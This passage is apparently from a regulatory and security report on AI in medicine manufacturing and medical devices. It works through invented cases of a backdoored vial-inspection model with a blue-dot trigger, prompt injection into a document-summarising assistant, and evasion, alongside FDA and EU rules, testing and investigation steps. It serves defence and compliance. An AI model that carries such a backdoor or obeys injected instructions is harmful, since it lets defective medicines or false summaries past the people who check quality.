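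Many companies' routine tests are easier than this. Posset and colleagues allow a reduced kit of more obvious defects, such as big particles or empty containers, for the tests before and after each batch. A model that has become worse at finding hairline cracks would still pass. The ECA Academy, an industry training organisation, explains in its *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* that these tests mainly confirm that cameras, lights and connections work. During qualification, the company measures how well the machine detects defects, and the Academy assumes that this won't change from day to day while the system is under change control. This approach is sensible for faults such as a broken lamp or a loose cable, but the assumption fails if an intruder replaces the model file without going through change control.

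Replaying stored images is an easy way to check for this. A static model should give the same image the same score every time, so the company could run 10,000 stored test images every night and investigate any difference. The replay would expose a replaced model or altered image-processing software, but not a backdoor that was already there when the company recorded the original scores. The company also needs to keep the images confidential, because an intruder who had them could build a replacement model that behaves correctly on those images.

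Independent sampling of accepted vials can find errors that the company did not think to put in a kit. Inspectors already sample each batch to check that the defect rate is within an agreed limit. A sample of 500 vials from the weakened model's batch of 100,000 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the ten missed defects. Over ten batches, this rises to about 40%. Posset and colleagues also suggest revalidating a machine by manually re-inspecting a sample. If that sample were 5,000 vials from one batch, the chance would also be about 40%. They regard consistently good sampling results as continuous confirmation of the validated state. This is reasonable for a large failure, but a run of clean samples is weak evidence against an attack this small, and human inspectors also miss some defects.

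None of these tests would reliably find the blue-dot backdoor, so the company would have to rely on its checks of the training data to catch it.

### Known failures in medicine manufacturing

The evidence that people can attack these systems comes mostly from experiments and other industries. Two recent failures in medicine manufacturing involved no attacker, but they show how an AI tool's errors can get past the people who are supposed to check them.

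Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes the first in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European company had built a tool that proposed a risk level for each deviation, and its quality staff approved the proposals one by one. Months later, a periodic review compared the results by site and found that one site's deviations had always been rated low or medium. The tool had learned from a site that makes sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low or medium. Some of the site's deviations should have been rated high.

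Each proposal had looked plausible on its own. The document assistant's owner could run the same kind of comparison by supplier and look for one whose summaries never mention a failed result. The owner would then have to count the failures in that supplier's original certificates, because a good supplier with no failures would also have summaries that mention none.

The second case is FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a small drug manufacturer in Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. FDA investigators found that it had distributed products without validating its process. The company replied that it had not known validation was legally required because the AI agent had never mentioned it. This omission was accidental, but a planted one would mislead the document assistant's reviewer in much the same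 way.

A small number of public cases would not show that attacks are rare. The FDA expects companies to keep their investigations into affected batches and make them available to inspectors, but this does not make the investigations public.

### Investigating suspected poisoning

Suppose an inspector sampling accepted vials finds a cracked one with a small blue dot near the base. If one vial in a million has such a dot by chance and one in a thousand is defective, about one vial in a billion should have both. The company can test within the hour whether the dot made the model accept the vial by putting blue dots on some vials it knows are cracked and running them through a copy of the model. If the model rejects them without dots and accepts them with dots, it has a backdoor.

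US law requires companies to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, whether or not they have distributed the batch. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the investigation must extend to other batches and products that may be associated with the problem. If the same contractor labelled images for a second product, the company must investigate that product too. The EU's chapter on complaints and recalls also covers root causes and corrective action, according to ECA Academy's *Complaints and Recalls*.

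Most of the records that the investigators need must already exist.

| Step | Records needed | Consequence if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | Approved hash of the model file, access logs | The company can't tell whether it trained a bad model or someone replaced a good one |
| Date the exposure | Origin of each training image, the dataset used for each model, installation dates | Every model the company has trained is suspect |
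| Identify affected batches | The model version in each batch record | Every batch since the first model is suspect |
| Decide on re-inspection or recall | Images of accepted vials, distribution records | The company has to assume the worst about each batch |
| Retrain | Images from trusted sources, training code and settings | The company has to collect and label new images |
| Revalidate | Requirements, test plan, test images with their labels, earlier results | The company can't show that the new model is as good as the old one was supposed to be |

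To freeze the system, the company stops using the model and copies the model file, training data and logs before attempting any repairs. It can then switch to manual inspection. The European Commission already expects companies to have a documented and tested alternative for critical processes in case a system breaks down, but the company may not have planned for manual inspection to last months.

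The exposure period starts on the day the first poisoned model went into use, which may be long before the first marked vial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model went live on 1 June, the inspector found the dot on 10 September, and the line inspected 40 batches, or four million vials, in that time. If an earlier model was also trained on the contractor's images, the period starts earlier. US law requires complete production and control information for each batch (eCFR, *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records*), but a company might record only that the machine inspected the batch, and not which model version it used.

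The company can re-inspect the batches still in its warehouse. Posset and colleagues warn that a machine that missed a defect will probably miss it again, so people or a different system should do the re-inspection. For batches already on the market, the company has to consider a recall. EMA, the EU's medicines agency, explains that the risk determines how far a recall goes. A company might retrieve a batch only from pharmacies and wholesalers, or also from patients.

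If the company kept a photograph of every accepted vial, it can search all four million for blue dots with a few lines of ordinary code. If it finds 12 cracked vials with dots, all in three batches, it has good grounds for treating those batches differently from the other 37. Without the images, it could only take samples, which would probably miss marked vials this rare. The PIC/S draft would have companies keep the images used for testing but does not mention production images, so many companies may not have them.

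The search finds only the trigger that the company knows about. Once the company has a clean model, it should also run the stored images through that model and have inspectors look at every vial that the old model accepted and the new one rejects.

The company should test the new model on newly collected images that the contractor has never handled. The test should include cracked vials with blue dots, which the model must reject. Passing shows that this backdoor is gone, but the data could still contain others. The company also has to address the cause, for example by having its own staff relabel a sample of every delivery, and later check that this works.

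After a prompt injection, the company has to trace the affected records rather than retrain a model. It has to find every document from the supplier, every summary that used one and every decision based on those summaries, and then have someone read the originals. If a false document was in the retrieval store, summaries for other suppliers may also be wrong, and the company can find them only if the tool logged which documents it retrieved for each case.

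### When a supplier changes the model

A host can change the document assistant's behaviour without attacking anyone, for example by installing a better model, adjusting a safety filter or adding hidden instructions. The company's own configuration stays the same, so its change control records nothing, but its test results describe a system it no longer uses.

The first defence is version pinning, in which a customer requests a particular dated version of a model instead of a general name that may start to refer to a newer one. Many hosts allow this, but pinning may fix only the model, not the filters and routing around it. Anthropic's system, for example, passes some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model. Hosts also retire old versions, sometimes before a customer has finished testing the replacement. A company that runs a model on its own servers avoids these problems and can check the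 file's hash, but it must secure and maintain the model itself.

The contract can cover some of what pinning does not. Under the European Commission's draft revision of Annex 11, a contract with a service provider would set out how the provider releases new versions, whether the manufacturer can test them first, and how the provider communicates quality and security issues. For a hosted language model, the manufacturer should try to include changes to filters and routing, and a notice period long enough for revalidation. A medicine manufacturer may have little power to negotiate this with a large AI company, but it would still be fully responsible for the system under the draft. If the provider refuses, the manufacturer can use the tool for less important work or choose another provider.

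The draft would also have companies look for undocumented changes, for example by auditing the configuration. A customer can't audit a hosted model, so it has to test the model's behaviour instead. In a regression test, the company regularly sends the model the same documents and checks the summaries against known answers. The wording may vary between runs, so the test should check facts, such as whether the summary includes every result above its limit.

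The test needs enough failed results to reveal omissions. If an update causes the model to leave out 5% of failed results, a test with 20 of them has a 36% chance of showing no omissions, while one with 200 will almost certainly show some. The company should also include certificates with hidden instructions in the test, because an update could make the model easier to manipulate without changing its ordinary summaries. It should run the test through the same account and software as real cases, since a different route might reach a different model.

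GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing whether to keep language models out of critical manufacturing uses. If the final rules allow such uses, a silent update to a model could directly affect decisions about product quality.

### Does a security patch need a full retest?

A company that delays a security patch leaves a known vulnerability open, but installing the patch immediately may mean running an untested system. The Commission's draft revision of Annex 11 would have companies install patches promptly, and perhaps immediately for critical vulnerabilities, but would also require requalification and validation after any significant change that could affect product quality. The PIC/S draft would have companies assess every change to a model or its surrounding system and fully justify any decision not to retest. Neither draft would require a full retest after every patch.

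A reasonable way to decide whether a patch requires repeating the full acceptance test is to measure whether it changes the model's outputs. For example, if the company patches the operating system on the computer beside the vial line, it can confirm that the model file still has the approved hash and replay the 10,000 stored images. If every score is unchanged, the company has a good case for skipping the full test. It should still run some real vials to check that the camera and the reject arm work.

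Some patches change the scores slightly. A fix to the software that decodes the camera's images might alter a few pixels, and a new mathematical library might round numbers differently. Most vials still get the same result, but one that scored just above the reject threshold may now fall below it. The company should look closely at images near the threshold and repeat the tests for the affected types of defect. If any defective vial changes from "reject" to "accept", a limited retest is hard to justify.

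Adversarial training and retraining to remove a backdoor are security measures too, but both require the full acceptance test. Adding an injection filter to the document assistant doesn't change the model, but it does change what the tool does. The filter might block a genuine deviation report because the report contains a phrase such as "ignore the previous result". The company needs to test how many attacks the filter stops and how many ordinary documents it blocks, and repeat the summary tests if the filter edits the text.

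When a patch can't wait, the company can install it and hold the batches inspected afterwards until the retest is complete. It can then release them if the model passes, or have people re-inspect them if it fails. The company could instead disconnect the computer from the network until it has tested the patch, which the Commission's draft recommends for systems that miss critical patches. Disconnection works for the inspection model, which needs only its own camera and a connection to the batch record. The document assistant can't work without its host, so the company would have to switch it off and have reviewers read the original documents.

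## What security evidence does the FDA ask of AI-enabled medical devices?

Medical device makers have a harder time patching their products because the devices are in hospitals they don't control. US law requires many of these makers to keep supplying patches after the sale, and to show the FDA beforehand how they will do it.

Neither of the vial company's systems is a medical device, since a factory camera and a document summariser do not diagnose or treat patients. Suppose instead that a company sells a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It trained the model on labelled images from ten hospitals, and each customer connects the program to its own image archive. (This company is invented too.)

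Three documents apply to the company, and they differ in legal force. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is law. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final guidance, in which "should" means that something is recommended but not required. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI security most directly, but it is draft guidance, so the company can't treat it as the agency's settled view.

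### What the statute requires

Congress passed section 524B in December 2022, and it has applied to new applications since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software that the maker has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB or serial port is enough, even if the maker never meant the device to go online. The X-ray program is clearly a cyber device under this definition.

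The maker of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for disclosing them in coordination with the people who report them;
- maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible if a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks (failure to do this is a prohibited act);
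- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

These duties suit ordinary software better than trained models. The bill of materials would list PyTorch, for example, so the company could quickly check whether it had installed the malicious package of December 2022. But the FDA's advice on the bill of materials does not cover pretrained networks or training sets. The company could add an entry for each, with its supplier and hash, to help it check whether it had used the affected version if a supplier later reported poisoning.

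Patching is also slower. If a researcher finds a backdoor in the X-ray model, the company has to retrain and retest it, which could take months. Until then, the company may have to tell hospitals to read scans without the program. The FDA accepts such compensating measures for devices already on the market when a full redesign isn't possible.

### The general cybersecurity guidance

The current guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced a June 2025 version. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA issued it as "Level 2" guidance, a category for minor changes. The FDA revised the guidance mainly to match a new quality-system regulation.

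The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks having its submission rejected. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to resist a newly discovered threat. The agency might ask for more data, and if the data were inadequate, it would probably reject the claim of equivalence.

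The main document is a security risk management report, which contains the threat model, the risk assessment, the bill of materials and an assessment of known vulnerabilities and unresolved bugs. It should let a reviewer trace each threat to the test of the control that addresses it. The FDA suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay traffic. For the X-ray program, that attacker could change a scan between the archive and the model, so evasion belongs in the threat model even though the guidance doesn't name it. The FDA also wants the threat model to include supply-chain risks, so risks from the ten hospitals, the labelling contractor and any pretrained network fit there.

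The guidance recommends at least four "views" of the system, each with diagrams and text. They cover the whole system, the delivery of updates, the individual functions that an attacker could misuse, and attacks that could harm many patients at once. The last view is especially relevant to machine learning because every customer has the same model, so a backdoor in it would be present in every hospital from the day the model was installed.

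### Safety risk and security risk

Device makers usually manage safety risks under ISO 14971, an international standard. They identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, control the risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AAMI CR34971, published in 2022 by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, is a voluntary guide to applying this process to machine learning. It keeps the same steps but adds hazards to look for, including badly managed data, bias, weak data security, users who trust the output too much, and models that continue to learn after release.

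The X-ray company might use it to write down a chain of events: a contractor labels some collapsed lungs as normal, the model learns to miss similar ones, a busy doctor relies on the model, and a patient gets treatment too late. If the contractor is merely careless, the company can estimate how often this will happen from the error rate in a sample of labels, but past error rates are little help in predicting what a malicious contractor will do.

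For this reason, the FDA recommends a separate security risk assessment, based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness rather than how often it has caused trouble. A bug that shows up once in a million scans may be acceptable as a safety risk, but an attacker who learns what triggers it can cause it every time, as with the blue dot on the vial. The FDA points to two other AAMI documents, TIR57 and SW96, for ways to connect the two assessments, so that a security threat that could injure a patient also appears in the safety file.

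### The draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on 7 January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027. No final version seems to have appeared since. Some of the draft's references are out of date, including one to the 2023 edition of the cybersecurity guidance, which the FDA has since replaced.

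The cybersecurity section lists seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen. The FDA also suggests controls that device makers may "consider".

| Risk | What the attacker does | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Injects fake or maliciously altered data | Validating, authenticating and cleaning data; anomaly detection; hashes; adversarial training |
| Model inversion or stealing | Uses forged or altered data to infer details of a model or copy it | None listed specifically |
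| Model evasion | Crafts inputs that the model classifies wrongly | Adversarial training; strict input checks |
| Data leakage | Gains access to sensitive training or patient data | Access controls; encryption; removal of identifying details |
| Overfitting | Makes the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data | Differential privacy; secure multi-party computation; data authentication; watermarking; continuous monitoring |
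| Model bias | Manipulates training data, exploits existing biases or plants a backdoor | The same as for overfitting |
| Performance drift | Gradually shifts the input data | Probably the same (the FDA's heading ends in "etc.") |

The list is a useful prompt, but its categories are rather muddled. It mentions backdoors only under bias, although a backdoor that makes a model miss collapsed lungs need not involve bias in the usual sense. Its description of model stealing mentions forged data, but Tramèr and colleagues copied models with ordinary queries. Watermarking can prove who owns a stolen model, but it does not reduce overfitting. Secure multi-party computation protects patients' privacy by letting hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data. It can also make poisoning harder to find, because nobody can look at another hospital's images.

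The draft's seven example threats do not include prompt injection, and any summary that lists it among them has added it. The omission does not affect the maker of the X-ray classifier, because the classifier takes no instructions. A company that builds a device on a language model should still include prompt injection in its threat model, because the seven are only examples and the FDA also asks for any "unique considerations related to AI cybersecurity".

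### What goes into the submission

If the FDA finalised the draft as it stands, it would recommend adding the following to the cybersecurity part of a submission, under the heading "Cybersecurity/Interoperability":

- AI-specific entries in the threat model, the risk assessment, the risk management report and the labelling;
- an explanation of why the security tests suit the risks of the model, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum;
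- one or more security use case views that cover the AI;
- a description of the controls on data, including access controls, any encryption, and the removal of identifying details from sensitive data.

A security use case view follows one function through the system and shows where an attacker could interfere. For the X-ray program, the company might draw the path of a scan from the X-ray machine to the archive, the model and the doctor's worklist. It would explain what happens if someone alters the image in the archive, and whether a signature would expose the change. The company would also show how the program checks the hash of the model file at startup, and what happens when a check fails, since rejecting every unsigned image protects against tampering but could leave an emergency department without results.

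Other relevant evidence includes software test results, which belong in the software documentation, and a performance monitoring plan, which belongs in the risk management file. The FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k), but it may make one a condition of approval for devices that need the more demanding premarket approval.

Some of the draft's advice on clinical testing also helps with security. The FDA wants companies to keep test data hidden from the developers and to report results separately by hospital and by equipment. Hiding the test data gives a contractor who has poisoned the training set less chance of influencing the test, and reporting results separately may reveal that a model does badly on images from one hospital. Neither measure would expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test images.

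### Would fuzz and penetration tests find a backdoor?

In fuzz testing, a tool sends a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes, freezes or memory errors. This might reveal that a damaged image file lets an attacker run code on the hospital's computer. It would almost certainly miss a backdoor, because a scan with a trigger is a valid file and the program responds with a valid answer, "no collapsed lung". The tool cannot check whether that answer is correct.

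The company could change the test by starting from X-rays of known collapsed lungs, altering them at random and checking that the model still flags them. But suppose the trigger is a five-by-five block of pixels, each black or white, at one place in a 1,000-by-1,000 image. There are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible patterns and nearly a million places to put them. A tool that tried one random pattern in one random place 100 times a second would need about 10,000 years on average to hit the trigger. Backdoors often respond to rough copies of their triggers, so the real search might be much shorter, but it could easily still be impractical.

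Penetration testers try to break into the system as an attacker would. They might find that the vendor's maintenance account can overwrite the model file, or that anyone on the network can add images to the training store. Closing those routes would help prevent a backdoor. Testers assigned only to networks and passwords would not find a backdoor already in the model's parameters, because they would have no reason to look there.

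The company can widen the penetration test by giving the testers the model file and hiring some who know machine learning. They could then try trigger inversion, which worked well for simple triggers in Kaneko's experiments and poorly for complicated ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, at least in simple kinds of model. The FDA recommends that penetration test reports state the testers' expertise and independence and the scope of the test, so a reviewer should be able to see whether anyone examined the model.

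A company that ran only the two minimum tests would therefore have almost no evidence about poisoning. The origin of the training images and the results of relabelling a sample would be much better evidence. The company would also struggle to explain why the two tests suited its model, which the AI draft separately asks it to do.

### Planned retraining

The company wants to retrain its model every year on new scans. Normally, it would have to decide each time whether the change needed a new submission. With an optional predetermined change control plan, it can describe the changes in advance and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make them without another submission. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

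If the plan ignores security, the FDA may never review the security of the retraining. The documents that section 524B requires accompany an application, and a change under an authorised plan doesn't need one. A company that does apply may need only a short security file. The FDA names some changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including algorithm changes that don't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. For these, it suggests submitting a reference to the earlier vulnerability plan, a statement about critical vulnerabilities, and the bill of materials.

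Retraining on poisoned images would fit that description exactly. The FDA probably had ordinary algorithms in mind, and it says that it will take known security concerns into account whatever the change. Still, the company shouldn't use the example as a reason to leave poisoning out. A good protocol for retraining would include:

- the origin, labeller and hash of every new image;
- a sample of the new images that the company's own radiologists relabel;
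- a test on images that no data supplier has handled, including any triggers known from earlier incidents;
- a comparison of the old and new models on stored scans, with a review of every collapsed lung that only the old model flags;
- a repeat of the evasion tests, since a new model may have new weaknesses;
- a signed model file and a tested way to return to the previous version.

The protocol should also say that the company will not release the model under the plan if any of these checks fails.

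Because the images come from ten hospitals, the company can also use the images from nine to check those from the tenth. Suppose the tenth hospital sends 500 new images, and someone there has labelled 20 collapsed lungs as normal and added a trigger to each. The other 480 are labelled correctly, 400 as normal and 80 as collapsed lungs. The company trains a temporary model without the tenth hospital's data and runs it on the 500 images. If the model detects 95% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of normal scans, it will flag about 59 of the images labelled normal, 19 of them poisoned. A radiologist can look through 59 images in an afternoon and would probably notice the same odd mark on about a third of them. The check fails if several hospitals have the same poison or if the attacker uses clean labels, and checking every hospital requires ten extra training runs.

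### Devices that use generative AI

The 2025 draft deals mainly with models that classify or predict. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, such as a program that drafts X-ray reports or advises patients in conversation. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, so companies have nothing to comply with yet. A draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor.

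Sources disagree on whether any generative AI device is on sale. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, names UpDoc as a counterexample in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, so the two sources may be counting differently. This design is also sensible for security. If the protocol really is fixed code, an injected instruction can corrupt the conversation but can't rewrite the protocol, although it might still feed the protocol false information.

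The discussion paper includes a possible grid for rating risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm an incorrect output could do. Innolitics reports that suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is near the low end and advising a patient how to adjust their insulin is near the high end. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the insulin advice less directive.

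The grid does not measure how easily someone could cause the incorrect output. Suppose two programs give the same insulin advice, but one reads only a glucose meter and the other also reads the patient's email. They would be in the same place on the grid, yet anyone who knows the patient's email address could try to inject instructions into the second program. A company would need to show this difference in its threat model.

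The paper includes prompt injection in one of ten proposed elements of benchmark testing, but the FDA does not list cybersecurity among the paper's main topics. According to Innolitics, this element, S.2, would test whether a device stays within its approved scope under adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. The manufacturer would test the finished device, including its prompts and filters, not just the foundation model.

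This would improve on the 2025 draft, but a fixed benchmark can make a device seem more secure than it is. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed that a model that resists one attacker can fail against a better-trained one. A company would have to keep updating the attacks and include those that arrive in scans and records as well as in the patient's own messages. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA also asks whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets. Secret test sets would make it harder for a developer, or an attacker who supplied the model, to prepare for the test.

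The FDA treats agentic systems separately. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that many of their uses, such as coordinating care, may fall outside the FDA's authority, but software that controls another medical device would probably fall within it. The proposed benchmark would check whether an agent detects errors in its tools and stops for human approval before any irreversible action. Human approval would also limit the damage from an injection if the person sees the original evidence as well as the agent's account of it.

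### Foundation-model master files

A company that builds a device on someone else's foundation model usually can't tell the FDA how the supplier trained the model. The discussion paper suggests a voluntary "master file", which the supplier would send to the FDA in confidence. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions, with the supplier's permission.

According to Hall Render, the file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, safeguards, commitments about updates, and the availability of audit logs. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective.

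Information about training data and safeguards would help the FDA judge the risk of poisoning, but the device maker might never see it and would still be writing a threat model for a component it couldn't inspect. Suppliers may see little reason to take part, and the FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful, given their "limited incentive to disclose". A maker should therefore try to get a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates and incidents, as the owner of the document assistant should.

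The FDA has not decided how to treat a supplier's model update. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change. A predetermined change control plan is one possibility, but Hall Render points out that a manufacturer can't easily specify in advance what a supplier's next model will do. The manufacturer could at least specify the tests that any new version must pass, including injection tests, and keep using the old version until the new one passes.

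### The argument over monitoring

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea of the grid but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber doesn't want the grid to become a new system of device classes, and it wants tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency".

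The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not presume software is riskier because patients use it. That is reasonable for a program that prepares questions for a later appointment. But patients are less able than doctors to recognise bad advice, and the injected recommendations in the study by Lee and colleagues looked much like normal ones. A company that wants a lower risk rating for a patient-facing program should have to show what would stop a manipulated answer before the patient acted on it.

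The FDA's authority is also in dispute. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's power over devices that can do a doctor's work. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how a company should write the design requirements that would determine its pass marks. This gap affects security too, because a company can't set a pass mark for injection tests until it has decided which instructions the device must never follow.

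The question that matters most for security is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would benefit commercially from cheaper submissions, strongly favours this. It argues that a pre-launch study measures one version of a model on one set of patients, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the device. It has also proposed repeating performance tests every night, which could reveal that a supplier had changed its model without notice.

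Monitoring works well against drift and silent updates, but it is a poor substitute for security testing. If an attacker manipulates only a few outputs, clinicians who review a random sample will probably miss them, just as inspectors who sample accepted vials can miss a rare defect. The clinicians might not recognise a manipulated output even if they saw one. A nightly test would also miss the attack if the test cases did not contain the attacker's instructions. The FDA could accept smaller clinical studies before sale and still require full evidence about training data, injection and access. However, it may not accept smaller studies, since Lenz recalls that the agency has previously offered to rely on later data but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

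## What must medicines manufacturers document about the security of their models?

Medicine manufacturers generally keep the security evidence for their production software at the plant and show it to inspectors during visits, whereas device makers send theirs to the FDA before selling the product. No manufacturing rule now in force in the EU or the US mentions data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. Manufacturers must still document these threats under general rules on risk assessment, validation and records, and two EU drafts would make some of these requirements more specific.

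### Current rules and drafts

The 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies in the EU. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, says that until the new Annex 22 on AI takes effect, companies must apply Annex 11 with support from Annex 15 (the EU guideline on qualification and validation), ICH Q9(R1) (an international guideline on quality risk management) and industry guides. ICH Q9(R1) probably matters most for security. A company that knows a labelling contractor could poison its images would struggle to justify a risk assessment that omits that risk, and an inspector can already ask about it.

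The drafts of Annex 22 and a revised Annex 11 date from July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with EMA wrote them in cooperation with PIC/S, along with a revised chapter on documentation. The public could comment until 7 October. In February 2026, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on Annex 22 and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. By June, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), this had moved to early 2027. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Bhandari wrote about it in Pharmaceutical Online.

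The wording of Annex 22 may still change a good deal. Officials at the June meeting also wanted to align it with planned general guidance on good machine learning practice, and a proposed EU Biotech Act would legally require EMA to develop AI guidance, including for manufacturing.

### Annex 22, clause by clause

The six-page PIC/S draft names none of the attacks in the NIST taxonomy, but several of its clauses would help against them.

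| Clause | What the company should do | Where it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Hold and review the documentation, even if a supplier trained or tested the model | Poisoned networks or labels from outside | A dishonest supplier can write tidy records |
| 3.1 | Describe the inputs and identify erroneous or biased ones | Evasion, if someone thinks of it | Altered inputs that look ordinary |
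| 5.3 | Verify the labels of the test data | False labels in the test set | False labels in the training set |
| 6.2 | Restrict and log access to test data split from a larger pool, and keep no other copies | Theft of test images | Poison that was in the pool before the split |
| 7.4 | Keep the test data, test objects and access records | Investigations after an attack | Training data and production images |
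| 8.1, 8.2 | Record and review the features behind the model's decisions in testing | A model that relies on an odd mark | Triggers that no test image contains |
| 9.1, 9.2 | Log confidence scores in testing, and consider an "undecided" result | Small evasive changes | Confident wrong answers |
| 10.2 | Detect unauthorised changes to the tested model | A replaced model file | A poisoned model that the company approved |
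| 10.4 | Monitor whether inputs still fit the intended use | Crude tampering with the camera or lights | A few altered images among many |

None of the clauses deals with model extraction, inversion or membership inference.

The most serious gap concerns training data. The draft has two sections on test data and none on training data, although the Commission's summary of the consultation says that the annex emphasises the quality of training data. The draft requires test labels to have "a very high degree of correctness" but sets no standard for training labels. The vial company could follow every clause without finding out who labelled its 50,000 training images. Clause 2.2 does little to fill the gap, because it covers documentation of the activities that the draft describes, which include hardly any work on training data.

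The label check in clause 5.3 could expose a poisoner by accident. The draft lets the company either collect test images after training or split them from a common pool before training. If the company splits the contractor's pool, inspectors who verify every test label would find about 40 cracked vials marked "good", all with a blue dot. Test images collected separately would include none of these. To find the poisoning, the company would then have to relabel a sample of the training images, which the draft doesn't require.

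Clause 6.2 would bar employees from developing the model if they have ever had access to test data split from the pool. If a company is too small to keep its staff apart, clause 6.5 would let someone who might have seen the test data work on training, but only in a pair with a colleague who has not. Both clauses refer to employees or staff, so the company should write the restriction into its labelling contractor's contract. Keeping a copy of the test set on the computer beside the line for the nightly replay of stored images would break the ban on other copies, so the company could use a different set of images for the replay.

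Under clause 8, the company would record which features of each test image influenced the model, using heat maps or methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Someone would review these features before approving the test results. A heat map that highlights a blue dot and ignores a crack would be very good evidence of a backdoor, but a reviewer can find one only if the test set includes an image with both. If 40 of 10,000 test images produced such heat maps, a reviewer who looked at 200 random heat maps would have about a 55% chance of seeing at least one.

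An "undecided" result makes evasion harder. In the earlier linear-model example, a cracked vial had a 62% predicted probability of being defective, and the attacker could bring this below 50% by changing each pixel by only about 0.005. If the company sends every vial between 20% and 80% to an inspector, the attacker has to get below 20%, which takes a change of about 0.019 per pixel, almost four times as much. An "undecided" result does not help against the blue-dot backdoor, because a model with that backdoor can give a dotted vial a very low probability of being defective.

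Clause 10.2 is the closest the draft comes to a security requirement. It lets the company choose how to detect changes to the model, and a hash of the model file is the obvious choice. The company should also hash the image-processing software and the reject threshold, since an intruder could change those instead.

### Monitoring the human reviewer

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a company has tested a model less because a person makes the decision with the model's input. Bhandari describes this as a trade, because the person's work becomes part of the controlled process. The company would have to describe the person's responsibility, monitor their training and performance, and keep records of the reviews. For some uses, the person might have to review every output.

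Such monitoring could show whether the document assistant's reviewers protect against prompt injection. The quality department could plant ten summaries a month that each leave out a failed result, and count how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers read only the summaries and catch none, the company knows their approval gives no protection against this attack. The company would have to remove the planted summaries before anyone acted on them.

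The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) considers clause 10.5 too prescriptive and suggests that automated systems could flag anomalies so that experts review outputs only when necessary. This would save time and works for a model that fails visibly. However, a summary that lists nine normal results and omits a tenth may not look anomalous to software either.

ISPE also wants Annex 22 to state what regulators expect and leave the methods to companies, so it would cut much of the detail in clause 7.4 about which test records to keep. This would affect security because a company that discarded its test images could not check them later for blue dots. ISPE would keep the access controls and audit trail for test data but move them to another clause.

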